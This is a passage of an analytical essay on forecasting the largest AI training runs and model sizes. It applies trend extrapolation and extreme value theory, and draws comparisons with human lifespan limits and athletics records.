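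Developers have put a growing share of their training compute into reinforcement learning, which adds no parameters. Transformer reported in 2025 that the cost of this training was becoming comparable to that of pretraining. Musk said on 14 September 2026 that Grok 4.8, with 2.5 trillion parameters, would finish its initial training that week and start reinforcement learning, according to IT之家's *马斯克：Grok 4.8模型本周完成训练，参数量2.5万亿* (2026). Eight weeks later it was still in reinforcement learning, so its training compute had kept rising while its parameter count stayed the same.

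### The 2021 trend carried forward to 2026

The table extrapolates several size trends to December 2026. The first two are ordinary regressions on record-setting language models.

| Trend | Starting point | Growth a year | Parameters in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records to 2021: GPT-1, GPT-2, GPT-3, Switch, M6-10T | fitted line | 33× | 10^21 |
| Dense records to 2021: GPT-1, GPT-2, GPT-3, Megatron-Turing NLG (530 billion) | fitted line | 13× | 8 × 10^17 |
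| Villalobos and colleagues, all notable models, 2018–2022 | Switch | 8× | 3 × 10^17 |
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 2.3× | 4 × 10^13 |
| Villalobos and colleagues, models above the gap | Switch | none | 1.6 × 10^12 |

The first result is physically absurd because, at two bytes per parameter, a model of that size would fill the memory of about ten billion Nvidia Grace Blackwell GPUs.

The largest sizes made public are in the low trillions. In November 2025 Musk said that Grok 3 and Grok 4 used a model of 3 trillion parameters and that Grok 5 would have 6 trillion. The next models were smaller, with 1.5 trillion for Grok 4.5 and a planned 2 trillion for Grok 4.6, according to IT之家's *马斯克：Grok 4.6训练进入最后阶段，2万亿参数模型下周完成初步训练* (2026). Grok 4.6 came out on 12 August 2026. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) describes its successor, released in September, as having a larger base model. DeepSeek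 has a model of 1.6 trillion. Sizes for the leading OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models are not public, so Erdil's forecast of an 80% chance that most next-generation models would be larger than GPT-4 is hard to score.

In April 2026 Musk said that models of 6 and 10 trillion parameters were in training, but there is no public sign that either has been released. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026) reports that on 10 November even the 2.5-trillion-parameter Grok 4.8 was unreleased, and that Musk expected Grok 5 to surpass Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 within "2 or 3 months". Grok 5 may be the 6-trillion-parameter model, if the 2025 plan still holds. Even the 10-trillion-parameter model would only equal M6-10T in size and would be a hundred million times smaller than the first line in the table predicts.

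The flat trend comes closest, but this isn't a success for curve fitting, because the interval on its slope ran from −0.4 to +0.2 orders of magnitude a year, which allowed anything from a 60-fold fall to an eightfold rise over four and a half years. BizTechReports' *Frontier AI model growth slows as small models scale up* (2026) reports that the analyst firm Omdia, looking back in spring 2026, found that frontier models had grown only about 5% a year since 2021, after growing more than a hundredfold between 2019 and 2021. The GPT-3 to GPT-4 trend is perhaps the fairest test, because it already includes the slower growth after 2020, yet its projection is still 14 times Grok 4's 3 trillion parameters.

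### From a bound on compute to a bound on parameters

Someone who needs a limit on model size, to plan memory for instance, can start from a limit on compute instead. This takes two further assumptions: the number of training tokens per active parameter, r, and the share of parameters that are active, s. Since compute is 6 × active parameters × tokens, and tokens are r × active parameters,

total parameters = (1/s) × √(compute / 6r)

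Suppose no run will exceed 10^28 FLOP by some date. With 20 tokens per active parameter and a tenth of the parameters active, the largest model has √(10^28 / 120) ≈ 9.1 trillion active parameters and 91 trillion in total, and trains on about 180 trillion tokens. Other plausible values for these two ratios give very different model sizes for the same compute.

| Assumptions taken from | Tokens per active parameter | Active share | Active parameters | Total parameters |
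|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 214 | 100% | 2.8 trillion | 2.8 trillion |
| Chinchilla | 20 | 100% | 9.1 trillion | 9.1 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 400 | 5.5% | 2.0 trillion | 37 trillion |
| GPT-4 (leaked figures) | 46 | 16% | 6.0 trillion | 39 trillion |
| Chinchilla's ratio, DeepSeek-V3's active share | 20 | 5.5% | 9.1 trillion | 166 trillion |

The totals differ by a factor of about 60. A tenfold error in the compute bound would change them by a factor of only 3.2, because model size scales with the square root of compute, but a tenfold error in the active share would change them tenfold. Reinforcement learning lowers the sizes somewhat by leaving less compute for pretraining. If it takes half the compute, every size in the table falls by a factor of 1.4.

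A true upper bound must use the lowest values of r and s that any developer might choose, and M6-10T shows how low those values can be when a developer is aiming for a record size. A bound on models that companies would want to sell can use more ordinary values, but it will not cover models like M6-10T.

The active share matters just as much when compute must be estimated from an announced model size alone. The Standard's *DeepSeek to use more domestic chips like Huawei for AI training* (2026) reports that DeepSeek is training a 2-trillion-parameter model, and cites an estimate by Chinese media that such a model needs 50 to 60 trillion tokens and the computing power of 30,000 H100-class chips. If every parameter were active, training on 55 trillion tokens would take 6.6 × 10^26 FLOP, not far below Astra, and those chips would need about 21 months at 40% utilisation. With DeepSeek-V3's active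 share, the run would take 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP and about five weeks.

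## What does extreme value theory say about the largest of many values?

A line fitted to the top models shows roughly where the group will be at a given date, but not how far above the line the largest model should be. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest or smallest values in a sample, offers a way to estimate that distance. Engineers use it to set the height of flood defences, and insurers use it to price cover against rare disasters. Its basic form assumes that each value is an independent draw from one unchanging distribution. Training runs break this assumption because they grow every year, but the methods that allow for growth build on the basic form.

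### The largest of n draws

Let F(x) be the probability that a single run uses at most x FLOP. The largest of n runs is at most x only if every one of them is, and the probabilities of independent events multiply, so

P(largest ≤ x) = F(x)^n

With 50 runs, the largest has an even chance of being below x when F(x)^50 = 0.5, which makes F(x) about 0.986, so a single run has about a 1.4% chance of exceeding x. The maximum therefore depends almost entirely on the top few percent of the distribution, where there are few data.

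Suppose the base-10 logarithms of training compute follow a normal distribution with a mean of 24 and a standard deviation of 1. A typical run uses 10^24 FLOP, and about two-thirds of runs are within a factor of ten of that. For 50 runs, the expected logarithm of the largest is 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, which corresponds to 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP. For 100 runs, it is 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, or 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP. Further increases require many more runs. The expected maximum is 3.24 standard deviations above the mean for 1,000 runs and 4.86 for a million.

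The largest run is also easier to predict than an ordinary one. In this example, the middle 90% of single runs span a factor of almost 2,000, while the 90% range for the largest of 50 runs spans a factor of about 32, from 3.7 × 10^25 to 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP.

### The limit theorem and its three cases

Forecasters rarely know F precisely enough to calculate its 50th power accurately. The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem partly avoids this problem by showing that the maxima of very different distributions end up with one of only three shapes. *Forecasting extreme outcomes*, an introduction to the theorem for forecasters, compares it to the central limit theorem, under which the averages of large samples become normally distributed.

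As n grows, the maximum of n draws either creeps up to the highest possible value or increases without limit. To see its shape, one has to subtract a number bₙ and divide by a positive number aₙ, both chosen to suit the sample size. If the rescaled maximum then settles down to some distribution that is not just a single point, that distribution must be a generalised extreme value distribution:

G(z) = exp{−[1 + ξ(z − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ)}

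The formula applies wherever the expression in square brackets is positive. The location μ and the scale σ set the position and width of the distribution, although they differ from its mean and standard deviation. The shape parameter ξ controls the upper tail.

- **ξ = 0 (Gumbel).** The formula becomes exp{−exp[−(z − μ)/σ]}. There is no ceiling, but very large values are rare. Normal, exponential and log-normal draws all lead here.
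- **ξ > 0 (Fréchet).** There is no ceiling and the tail is heavy. Pareto distributions, which economists use for large fortunes, lead here. If ξ is 1/2 or more the variance is infinite, and if it is 1 or more so is the mean.
- **ξ < 0 (reversed Weibull).** No value can exceed the endpoint μ − σ/ξ, which is above μ because ξ is negative. Draws from a uniform distribution lead here.

The endpoint would give an upper bound, but it is extremely sensitive to the shape parameter ξ. In the table, the logarithm of the largest run has μ = 26 and σ = 0.4, and only ξ varies.

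| Shape ξ | Endpoint (FLOP) | 95th percentile of the largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 10^28 | 7.9 × 10^26 |
| −0.1 | 10^30 | 1.1 × 10^27 |
| −0.05 | 10^34 | 1.3 × 10^27 |
| 0 | none | 1.5 × 10^27 |
| +0.1 | none | 2.4 × 10^27 |

From the top row to the bottom, the 95th percentile only triples, while the endpoint rises by a factor of a million until there is no finite endpoint at all. A high percentile of a fitted distribution is therefore much safer to use than its endpoint.

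A forecaster with no data can also fit the distribution to a few judgements. *Forecasting extreme outcomes* gives the example of someone who puts the median of a maximum at 3, its 5th percentile at 1 and its 95th at 10. Solving for the distribution's three parameters from these percentiles gives μ = 2.41, σ = 1.52 and ξ = 0.32. If the units are 10^27 FLOP, the 99th percentile is then about 1.8 × 10^28 FLOP. The result is only as reliable as the three judgements, but it shows the forecaster what they imply about rarer outcomes.

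### Counting every run above a threshold

The oldest way to fit the theory to data is to divide the record into blocks, such as years, and keep only the largest value in each. This wastes information, since it would leave only 16 values for 2010 to 2025 and discard a year's second-largest run even if it was larger than most other years' maxima.

The peaks-over-threshold method keeps every value above some high threshold u. It relies on the Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem, which applies to the same distributions as the first theorem. For a high enough u, the amount y by which values exceed the threshold approximately follows a generalised Pareto distribution:

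P(excess ≤ y) = 1 − (1 + ξy/σᵤ)^(−1/ξ)

The shape ξ is the same as for the maximum, and the scale is σᵤ = σ + ξ(u − μ). If ξ is negative, the ceiling is u − σᵤ/ξ, which equals the one given earlier. If ξ is zero, the excesses follow an exponential distribution with mean σᵤ.

The threshold u is hard to choose. If it is too low, ordinary values bias the fit, because the theorem only describes the far tail. If it is too high, too few values remain for a reliable estimate. Statisticians usually try a range of thresholds and look for one above which the estimates settle. If the generalised Pareto distribution holds above u, raising the threshold should leave ξ unchanged and change the scale by ξ times the increase.

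Results often come as return levels. The m-run return level is the value that one run in m exceeds on average. If a share p of all runs is above the threshold, it equals

u + (σᵤ/ξ) × [(mp)^ξ − 1]

or u + σᵤ × ln(mp) when ξ is zero. Suppose a fifth of runs exceed 10^25 FLOP, and their logarithms exceed 25 by an exponentially distributed amount with mean 0.4. The 100-run return level is then 25 + 0.4 × ln(20) = 26.2, or 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP.

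The chance that at least one of the next 100 runs exceeds the 100-run return level is 63%, so that level is not a reliable upper bound for those runs. Lowering the chance to 5% requires roughly the 1,950-run return level, which is 2.4 × 10^27 FLOP, or 15 times higher.

### Compute or its logarithm?

All of these methods can be applied to either compute or its logarithm, but the shape parameter can differ between the two. The same set of runs can have a heavy tail in FLOP and a light tail in orders of magnitude. This happens when compute is log-normal, because its logarithm is then normal. It also happens when compute is Pareto-distributed, because each additional order of magnitude then cuts the share of runs above it by the same factor, so the logarithm has an exponential tail.

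| Compute | Logarithm of compute | ξ for compute | ξ for the logarithm | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-normal | Normal | 0 | 0 | None |
| Pareto with exponent α | Exponential | 1/α | 0 | None |
| Bounded, with ξ < 0 | Bounded | Negative | The same | On both scales |
| Heavier than any Pareto | Pareto | No limit exists | Positive | None |

Taking logarithms can turn a heavy tail into a light one, but it cannot create or remove a finite upper bound. If the base-10 logarithm of a run's compute cannot exceed 28, the run cannot exceed 10^28 FLOP, and vice versa. If fitting gives a finite upper bound on only one of the two scales, that bound must therefore be an artifact of the fitting.

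Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) describes the distribution of training compute as heavy-tailed, with a few models at the frontier and many smaller ones. Both a wide log-normal and a Pareto distribution fit that description, but they give very different maxima. In both columns of the next table, the logarithms of compute have a mean of 24 and a standard deviation of 1.

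| Number of runs | Expected largest, normal logarithms (FLOP) | Expected largest, exponential logarithms (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.5 × 10^25 | 8.5 × 10^25 |
| 50 | 1.8 × 10^26 | 3.2 × 10^27 |
| 100 | 3.2 × 10^26 | 1.5 × 10^28 |
| 1,000 | 1.7 × 10^27 | 3.1 × 10^30 |

For 10 runs the choice of distribution changes the answer by a factor of 2.5. For 100 runs it changes it by almost 50. (The values convert the expected logarithm back to FLOP. In the exponential column the mean of compute itself is infinite, which is a good reason to work with logarithms.)

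A good fit in the middle of the data does not show which column to use. Human height is a textbook example of a normal distribution, and *Forecasting extreme outcomes* used that distribution to predict the height of the tallest of about a billion men in North America, Europe and East Asia. It predicted 223 to 228 cm, but the tallest man in those regions is 236 cm. It also predicted 121 cm for the shortest woman, but an American woman who died in 2019 was 69 cm tall. Replacing the normal tail with a Pareto tail beyond two standard deviations raised the prediction for the tallest man to 252 to 269 cm, which is too tall, and the prediction for the shortest woman was still too tall.

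### Why log-normal maxima converge slowly

Both theorems describe what happens as the sample or the threshold increases without limit. For log-normal compute, ordinary samples are far from that limit. The maximum of log-normal draws eventually follows a Gumbel distribution. But fitting the Gumbel approximation to the largest of 50 runs from the earlier example gives a 13% chance that the largest run used a negative amount of compute, and a 95th percentile that is half the true value. On the logarithmic scale, the same approximation works tolerably and overestimates the 95th percentile by about 30%.

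Belzile, Davison and colleagues (2021), in *Is there a cap on longevity?*, explain that before the limit is reached, a generalised Pareto distribution with a slightly different shape ξ, which depends on the threshold, fits the tail better than the limiting distribution does. In the example, their formula gives ξ of about −0.15 for the logarithms and +0.80 for compute itself at the level that one run in 50 exceeds. At the level that one run in a million exceeds, the values are still −0.04 and +0.43, although the true limit is zero on both scales.

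An analyst with a few dozen runs could therefore wrongly infer a ceiling from a fit to the logarithms of FLOP, or an infinite variance from a fit to FLOP itself. The second error appears in *Forecasting extreme outcomes*, where simulations of log-normal maxima gave a Fréchet distribution with a small positive shape, probably because the samples were too small.

The first error matters more for an upper bound. If the threshold is at the top 10% of runs, the formula gives a shape of −0.27 for the logarithms. That shape implies a ceiling 3.4 standard deviations above the mean, or 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP. About one in every 2,900 runs drawn from the normal distribution that produced the data would exceed this supposed ceiling.

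### The dispute over a limit to human life

Researchers on ageing have far more data than researchers on AI, and they still disagree about whether there is a maximum age humans can reach. In 2016 Dong, Milholland and Vijg argued in *Nature* that the human lifespan has a fixed natural limit. Part of their evidence was that the highest age at death reported each year had stopped rising around 1995 and then begun to fall.

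Rootzén and Zholud (2017), in *Human life is unlimited*, attributed that fall to the number of people in the data. The data combined records from four countries covering different years, so the yearly number of deaths above age 110 varied from 0 to 42. The oldest person in a large group is usually older than the oldest in a small one. Using their estimate of mortality, the oldest of 42 such people should reach about 115.8 on average, and the oldest of 5 about 113.1. A list of training runs would show the same false decline if developers disclosed fewer models from one year to the next.

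Rootzén and Zholud instead fitted a generalised Pareto distribution to the number of years that 566 people had lived beyond 110, using only the most carefully verified records. The estimated shape parameter was −0.03, with a 95% interval from −0.12 to 0.06. This is consistent with an exponential distribution, which has no endpoint and would give a person of 110 and a person of 115 the same chance, about 47%, of living another year.

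Rootzén and Zholud also had to allow for how the records were collected. Most covered people who died between two dates, which left out anyone still alive at the end. When they deliberately ignored this for the Japanese data, the fit produced a lifespan limit of 116.0 years, which disappeared once they corrected for the omission.

A distribution with no upper limit can still give a useful bound on the largest value. Rootzén and Zholud predicted that the oldest person to die between 2018 and 2042 in western Europe, North America or Japan would probably be between 119 and 128. They made two estimates of how many people would die after age 110 in that period, about 3,000 and about 19,000. If people who reach 110 live another 1.34 years on average, the expected record is 121.5 for the smaller number and 124.0 for the larger, so a sixfold increase in the number of people raises it by only two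 and a half years.

Belzile and colleagues later combined several national datasets and found that the estimated limit on lifespan depended on the minimum age used as the threshold. With a threshold of 105, the estimate was about 135 years, with a 95% interval of 131 to 143. It rose to 147 with a threshold of 108, and to above 180 with a threshold of 110, if there was a limit at all.

The reason is the same slow convergence that produces false ceilings when logarithms are normally distributed. The risk of death is still rising at 105, and a generalised Pareto distribution fitted to a rising risk must have an endpoint. The risk appears to level off above about 109, but the number of people roughly halves with each extra year of age, so the theory fits best where there are the fewest observations. Belzile and colleagues concluded that any limit is well above the oldest age yet verified, but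 that a record of 130 is unlikely.

### Athletics records and changing conditions

Sport offers a test of extreme value theory, with thousands of precise measurements and records that people keep trying to break. John Einmahl and Jan Magnus estimated the best possible performance in each of 28 events in *Records in Athletics through Extreme-Value Theory* (2006; journal version 2008). They fitted their model to the top performances without using their dates.

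For the men's marathon, they used the personal bests of 1,546 runners. According to Tilburg University, where both worked, they concluded that men could improve on the world record, then 2:04:55, by at most 49 seconds, to about 2:04:06. Haile Gebrselassie beat that limit in 2008 by running 2:03:59. In April 2026 Sabastian Sawe ran 1:59:30, more than four and a half minutes under the limit (Associated Press, *Lowering the marathon mark*, 2026).

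The calculation may still have been right, because Einmahl and Magnus estimated what was possible with the knowledge, equipment and drug rules of the time, and running shoes have since changed a great deal. *Influence of advanced footwear technology on sub-2 hour marathon* (2021) includes the new shoes in an extreme value model, so the chance of a time under two hours depends on the equipment as well as the year. An endpoint estimated from past training runs would have the same weakness, because it would depend on chips and budgets staying as they were during those runs.

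More data helped with the 100 metres, where conditions seem to have mattered less. The original estimate of the men's limit was 9.29 seconds, based on 970 personal bests. *Ultimate 100m World Records Through Extreme-Value Theory* (2009) revised it to 9.51. In *Accurate Estimates of Ultimate 100-Meter Records*, Einmahl and He (2025) used 25,244 times from 5,618 men and got 9.56, which is 0.02 seconds below Usain Bolt's world record. They estimated a shape parameter of about −0.20.

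Einmahl and He give the true limit an even chance of being below 9.56 seconds, and they recommend a more cautious 95% bound of 9.49 seconds. Even this bound is 0.2 seconds slower than the first estimate. Their analysis used more than twenty times as much data as the first, and a method that allowed for differences between athletes.

### What AI forecasters use instead

Nobody appears to have published a fit of either extreme value distribution to the sizes of AI training runs. Published forecasts mostly extend a growth trend or add up the available resources. Epoch AI's projection of model counts works in the opposite direction from extreme value theory. It first estimates the largest run from investment, hardware and training time, then draws the other models from a historical distribution of compute relative to the largest. The spread of the other models therefore can't be used to check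 the estimate of the largest.

The nearest use of the theory in AI concerns running times. Tizpaz-Niari and Sankaranarayanan (2024), in *Worst-Case Convergence Time of ML Algorithms via Extreme Value Theory*, tested whether it could predict a piece of software's slowest case. For a server that applied filters to photos, they used the first 419 response times to predict the slowest of the next 4,000. They predicted 16.9 seconds, with a 95% interval of 15.4 to 18.4, and the slowest took 17.2. The method did less well on four common training algorithms, predicting the longest training time accurately in 57% of cases. The researchers could generate thousands of test cases, whereas forecasters have only a few dozen very large training runs.

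## How are extremes estimated when sizes keep growing?

A simple test shows how far training runs depart from the unchanging distribution that basic extreme value theory assumes. The test uses only the years in which records were broken, so it works for a distribution of any shape.

### Thirteen record years out of fifteen

Suppose each year's largest run were an independent draw from the same distribution. After n years, each of the n maxima would be equally likely to be the highest, so the latest year would set a record with probability 1/n. The first year counts as a record by convention. Wergen (2012), in *Records in stochastic processes*, adds up these probabilities to get the expected number of records. For 15 years,

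1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/15 ≈ 3.3

with a standard deviation of 1.3. Epoch AI has published a table of notable models up to September 2025, which gives the maxima below. The last column divides each one by the value of a straight line fitted to their logarithms.

| Year | Largest model | Training compute (FLOP) | Record? | Relative to trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | CNN Committee (MNIST) | 5.2 × 10^16 | yes | 0.2 |
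| 2012 | Unsupervised High-level Feature Learner | 6.0 × 10^17 | yes | 0.4 |
| 2013 | DistBelief NNLM | 2.6 × 10^18 | yes | 0.4 |
| 2014 | SNM-skip | 3.0 × 10^20 | yes | 10 |
| 2015 | AlphaGo Fan | 3.8 × 10^20 | yes | 2.8 |
| 2016 | GNMT | 6.6 × 10^21 | yes | 10 |
| 2017 | JFT | 8.4 × 10^20 | no | 0.3 |
| 2018 | ResNeXt-101 32x48d | 8.7 × 10^21 | yes | 0.7 |
| 2019 | AlphaStar | 1.1 × 10^23 | yes | 1.8 |
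| 2020 | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10^23 | yes | 1.1 |
| 2021 | FLAN 137B | 2.0 × 10^24 | yes | 1.5 |
| 2022 | Minerva | 2.7 × 10^24 | yes | 0.5 |
| 2023 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 5.0 × 10^25 | yes | 1.8 |
| 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | no | 0.3 |
| 2025 | Grok 4 | 5.0 × 10^26 | yes | 0.9 |

Thirteen of the 15 years set a record. If the distribution had never changed, the chance of 13 or more records would be about 4 in a billion.

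The result doesn't depend on any single estimate. The table lists AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP, but Rahman and colleagues estimated it at above 10^23. At about 2 × 10^23, it would make 2017 a record year, but 2018 and 2019 would no longer be record years. That leaves 12 record years, which still has a chance of only one in nine million. Starting the count in 2010 gives 13 record years out of 16.

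If the distribution never changed, the waits between records would also be very long. After 15 years, there would be a 50% chance of no new record in the next 15, and the average wait would be infinite. But Astra set a new record 14 months after Grok 4.

### Taking the trend out

The simplest remedy is to remove the growth, study what remains, and then put the growth back:

1. Fit a line to the logarithms of the yearly maxima. For the table, its slope is 0.66 orders of magnitude a year, or growth of 4.6×.
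2. Subtract the line and fit an extreme value distribution to the residuals, the distances of the maxima from the line. Their standard deviation is 0.56 orders of magnitude. A Gumbel distribution's standard deviation is 1.28 times its scale, which record theorists often write as β, so β is about 0.43.
3. Add the line back for the date of interest. For 2026 the line is at 2.7 × 10^27 FLOP. The fitted distribution has its median at 2.2 × 10^27 and its 95th percentile at 2.9 × 10^28.

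Astra, at about 9 × 10^26, falls at the 19th percentile of this distribution. That is low but unremarkable.

Detrending assumes that the residuals all come from one distribution, which is doubtful here because the maxima scatter much more widely up to 2017 than afterwards. A fit that starts in 2018 gives growth of 4.2× a year and a β of only 0.23.

The procedure also treats the line as if it were known exactly when fitting the tail. Statisticians avoid this by estimating the trend and the tail together. They let the location of the extreme value distribution move with time:

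μ(t) = μ₀ + μ₁ × t

They then choose the values of μ₀, μ₁, the scale and the shape that make the observed maxima most probable. Uncertainty about the slope makes the percentiles uncertain too. They can also let the scale change with time, though each extra parameter leaves less of the information in 15 observations for estimating the others.

The peaks-over-threshold method needs a similar change, because runs above a fixed threshold soon stop being extreme. No known run had reached 10^25 FLOP before GPT-4 in March 2023, but Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* counts more than 30 at that scale. The threshold has to rise with the trend, for instance by staying at a tenth of the current record.

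### Record theory with drift

The third approach keeps the simplicity of counting records. In the 1980s Ballerini and Resnick proposed a model of sports records in which the athletes steadily improve. For training runs, let the logarithm of the largest run in year n be

Xₙ = Yₙ + c × n

where c is the yearly drift and the Yₙ are independent draws from one distribution. Year n sets a record if Xₙ exceeds every earlier value. For the year i years before, this means that its random part must be below Yₙ + ci, because it has had i fewer years of drift.

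Ballerini and Resnick showed that the chance of a record settles at a constant above zero if the drift is positive and the distribution has a finite mean. The constant is usually hard to calculate, but it has a simple formula for Gumbel scatter. Franke, Wergen and Krug (2010), in *Records and sequences of records from random variables with a linear trend*, set out the derivation. If F(y) = exp(−e^(−y/β)) is the probability that a draw is below y, then

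F(y + ci) = F(y)^(αⁱ), where α = e^(−c/β)

Multiplying these for all the earlier years gives F(y) raised to the power α + α² + … + αⁿ⁻¹. A maximum from i years ago therefore counts as only a fraction αⁱ of a full competitor. Averaging over all values of y gives

P(record in year n) = 1 / (1 + α + α² + … + αⁿ⁻¹) = (1 − α) / (1 − αⁿ)

With no drift, α is 1 and the answer is 1/n, as before. With positive drift, αⁿ shrinks towards zero, leaving

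long-run probability of a record = 1 − e^(−c/β)

Growth of 5× a year is a drift of 0.7 orders of magnitude a year. If β is 0.3, which lies between the two values estimated from the residuals, then α = e^(−0.7/0.3) = 0.097, and the probability of a record in any year is about 0.90. Last year's maximum has about a tenth of the weight of this year's in the formula, and the maximum from the year before has about a hundredth. The formula predicts 13.7 record years out of 15, and 13 were observed.

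The shape of the scatter matters little here. When drift is large, only the previous year's maximum has much chance of preventing a new record. Franke and colleagues use this to derive an approximation for other distributions, which also gives about 0.90 for normal scatter with the same standard deviation.

But counting records is a poor way to measure the growth rate. Growth of 3× a year with the same β gives a record probability of 0.80 and 12.2 expected record years, so the observed 13 fits both 3× and 5×. Future gaps between records would be more informative, because the chance of two successive calendar years without a record is 1% at 5× a year and 4% at 3×.

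These two-year figures assume that one year's result does not affect the next, which is exactly true for Gumbel scatter. Researchers disagree about other distributions. Franke and colleagues simulated several and found that one record tends to make another less likely. *On the records* (2017) states that under linear drift one record makes another more likely. The simulated effect fades as drift grows relative to the scatter, so it should be small for AI.

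### Shift, number and spread

The yearly maximum can grow for three reasons. The whole distribution of run sizes can shift upwards, developers can carry out more runs, or run sizes can become more spread out.

Yang tested whether a growing number of competitors could explain why Olympic records fall far more often than an unchanging distribution would allow. If the number of competitors grows by a factor a between contests, the newest group's share of everyone who has ever competed approaches (a − 1)/a, and so does the chance of a record. Krug reports in *Records in a changing world* that Yang estimated a at 1.08 for each four-year period. That would give a record in only about 7% of contests, so Yang concluded that population growth was not the main cause.

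The two models can give exactly the same pattern of records. Under Gumbel scatter, a drift of c has the same effect as multiplying the number of draws each year by e^(c/β), or about 10 when c = 0.7 and β = 0.3. Telling whether runs grew larger or only more numerous therefore requires a count of the runs as well as the dates of the records.

Epoch AI's table lists 11 models from 2011 and 95 from 2024, so the annual count grew by about 18% a year. That growth alone would produce a record in about 15% of years. To match the drift model, the annual count would have had to grow from 11 models to more than a quadrillion by 2025.

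Adding more runs also has only a small effect on the size of the largest one. If the logarithms of run sizes are normally distributed, doubling the number of runs from 50 to 100 raises the expected maximum by only about a quarter of a standard deviation. With a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, that is a one-time 1.8-fold increase in the largest run. If the whole distribution instead shifts up by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, the largest run grows fivefold every year. Matching that growth only by adding runs would take about 380 runs instead of 50 in the first year, and a larger multiple each year after that.

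The expected maximum is more sensitive to the spread of the distribution than to the number of runs. Widening the distribution by a tenth raises the expected maximum of 50 runs by 0.22 orders of magnitude, almost as much as doubling their number. But even steady widening doesn't produce regular records. Krug studied distributions whose width increases as a power of time. If the yearly maxima were exponentially distributed with a width proportional to time, his formula would put the chance of a record in year 15 at about 18%, well above the 7% for an unchanging distribution but far below 90%.

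The AI data allow a rough division of growth at the top between the shift of the whole distribution, the number of models and their spread. The largest run grew by 8.9 orders of magnitude between 2011 and 2024. Notable models scatter around their trend by about 1.8 orders of magnitude, so going from 11 models to 95 would add about 1.6, less than a fifth of the total. Epoch AI's fitted growth rates for 2010–2024 give a similar result. They are 0.61 orders of magnitude a year for all notable models and 0.72 for the top ten. If the 0.61 rate measures the shift of the whole distribution, the shift accounts for about 85% of growth at the top, and number and spread together account for the other 15%.

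### A ceiling that moves

If the fitted shape parameter is negative, a time-varying model still has an endpoint, but it rises with the trend. In the earlier example with a location of 26, a scale of 0.4 and a shape of −0.2, no run could exceed 10^28 FLOP. If the location rises by 0.7 a year, which is growth of about 5× a year, the ceiling five years later is 3 × 10^31 FLOP. With growth of 3× a year, it is 2 × 10^30 FLOP. The ceiling limits how far a run can be above the trend on a given date, but not how high the trend itself can rise.

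Any bound for a future year therefore includes all the uncertainty about growth. With a β of 0.3, the 95th percentile of the largest run is six times the median. Growth of 5× a year produces runs six times as large as growth of 3× a year after three and a half years, and thirteen times as large after five. For forecasts more than three and a half years ahead, a better estimate of growth helps more than a better estimate of the tail.

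### When the trend itself changes

All these remedies assume that the past trend will continue. As of June 2007, the largest training run in Epoch AI's table was a language model trained with 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP. Sevilla and colleagues found that training compute doubled about every 21 months before 2010. A forecaster who extrapolated from the 2007 record at that rate would have expected the largest run to reach 1.6 × 10^21 FLOP by July 2025. Grok 4 used about 300,000 times as much, which is more than any plausible allowance for scatter around the old trend would have covered.

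Forecasters can test for changes of this kind by fitting lines with a bend or a jump and checking whether the better fit justifies the extra parameters. Epoch AI did this in 2024, and also tried a curve in which growth keeps accelerating. For all notable models, none of the alternatives reliably beat a straight line. For the top ten, a line with a bend did better than a straight line in all 1,000 resampled datasets, even without the two unusual AlphaGo systems. The bend was somewhere between late 2016 and mid-2019.

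Such tests detect a change only long after it has happened. Epoch AI required at least ten models on each side of a bend, so its method could not identify a slowdown starting in 2025 until ten more frontier models had come out. Refitting to recent data alone is too imprecise to solve this. For all notable models released between February 2022 and May 2024, the estimated growth was 4.4× a year, with a 90% interval from 1.5× to 11.8×.

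A forecaster can instead allow for changes in the growth rate. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance each year that growth drops permanently from 5× a year to the pre-2010 rate. The chance of five years without a drop is then 59%. With a β of 0.3, allowing for a drop lowers the 5th percentile of the largest run after five years by a factor of more than 150, but lowers the 95th percentile by a factor of only about 1.4, so the possibility of a slowdown is a weak reason to lower an upper bound.

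### Better explanatory variables than the date

Training runs grow because budgets rise and chips improve, so a trend fitted to dates goes wrong when those growth rates change. According to Epoch AI, training costs have been rising 3.5× a year, and the computing performance that a dollar buys has risen 1.49× a year since 2023. The product, 5.2× a year, is close to the measured growth in training compute. If spending growth fell to 2× a year, the product would fall to about 3×, while a line fitted to dates would continue at 5×.

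An extreme value model can use such a variable directly, as the marathon researchers did with running shoes. The location then depends on chip supply, for example:

μ(t) = a + b × log10(computing power of the available chips)

If the largest run always took the same share of the world's chips for the same length of time, b would be 1. Some support for this comes from Epoch AI, which found that the computing power used for frontier runs was growing about 2.4× a year, almost the same as the 2.3× for all Nvidia chips in existence. The rest of the growth in training compute came largely from longer runs. If b is 1 and chip supply keeps growing at the current 2.5× a year, the largest run grows about 100-fold in five years, compared with 3,100-fold if the 5×-a-year trend continues.

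Past data can't determine b precisely, because chip supply grew steadily over time for most of the period. That changed only when growth in chip sales slowed in 2024, and few record runs have come out since then. Chip supply also has to be forecast, unlike the date.

But some of that supply is visible in advance, because gigawatt-scale data centres take about two years to build. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to have the capacity of 3.7 million H100 chips by January 2028, compared with 1.5 million at the largest site in November 2026. The largest site's capacity would therefore grow about 2.2× a year, much closer to the recent growth in chip sales than to the 5× trend in training compute.

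## How much can a few uncertain observations support?

The extreme value examples so far assumed a known shape parameter ξ. A forecaster has to estimate ξ from the few largest runs, whose sizes are uncertain. A modest error in ξ can change the bound by several orders of magnitude.

### Ten runs above a threshold

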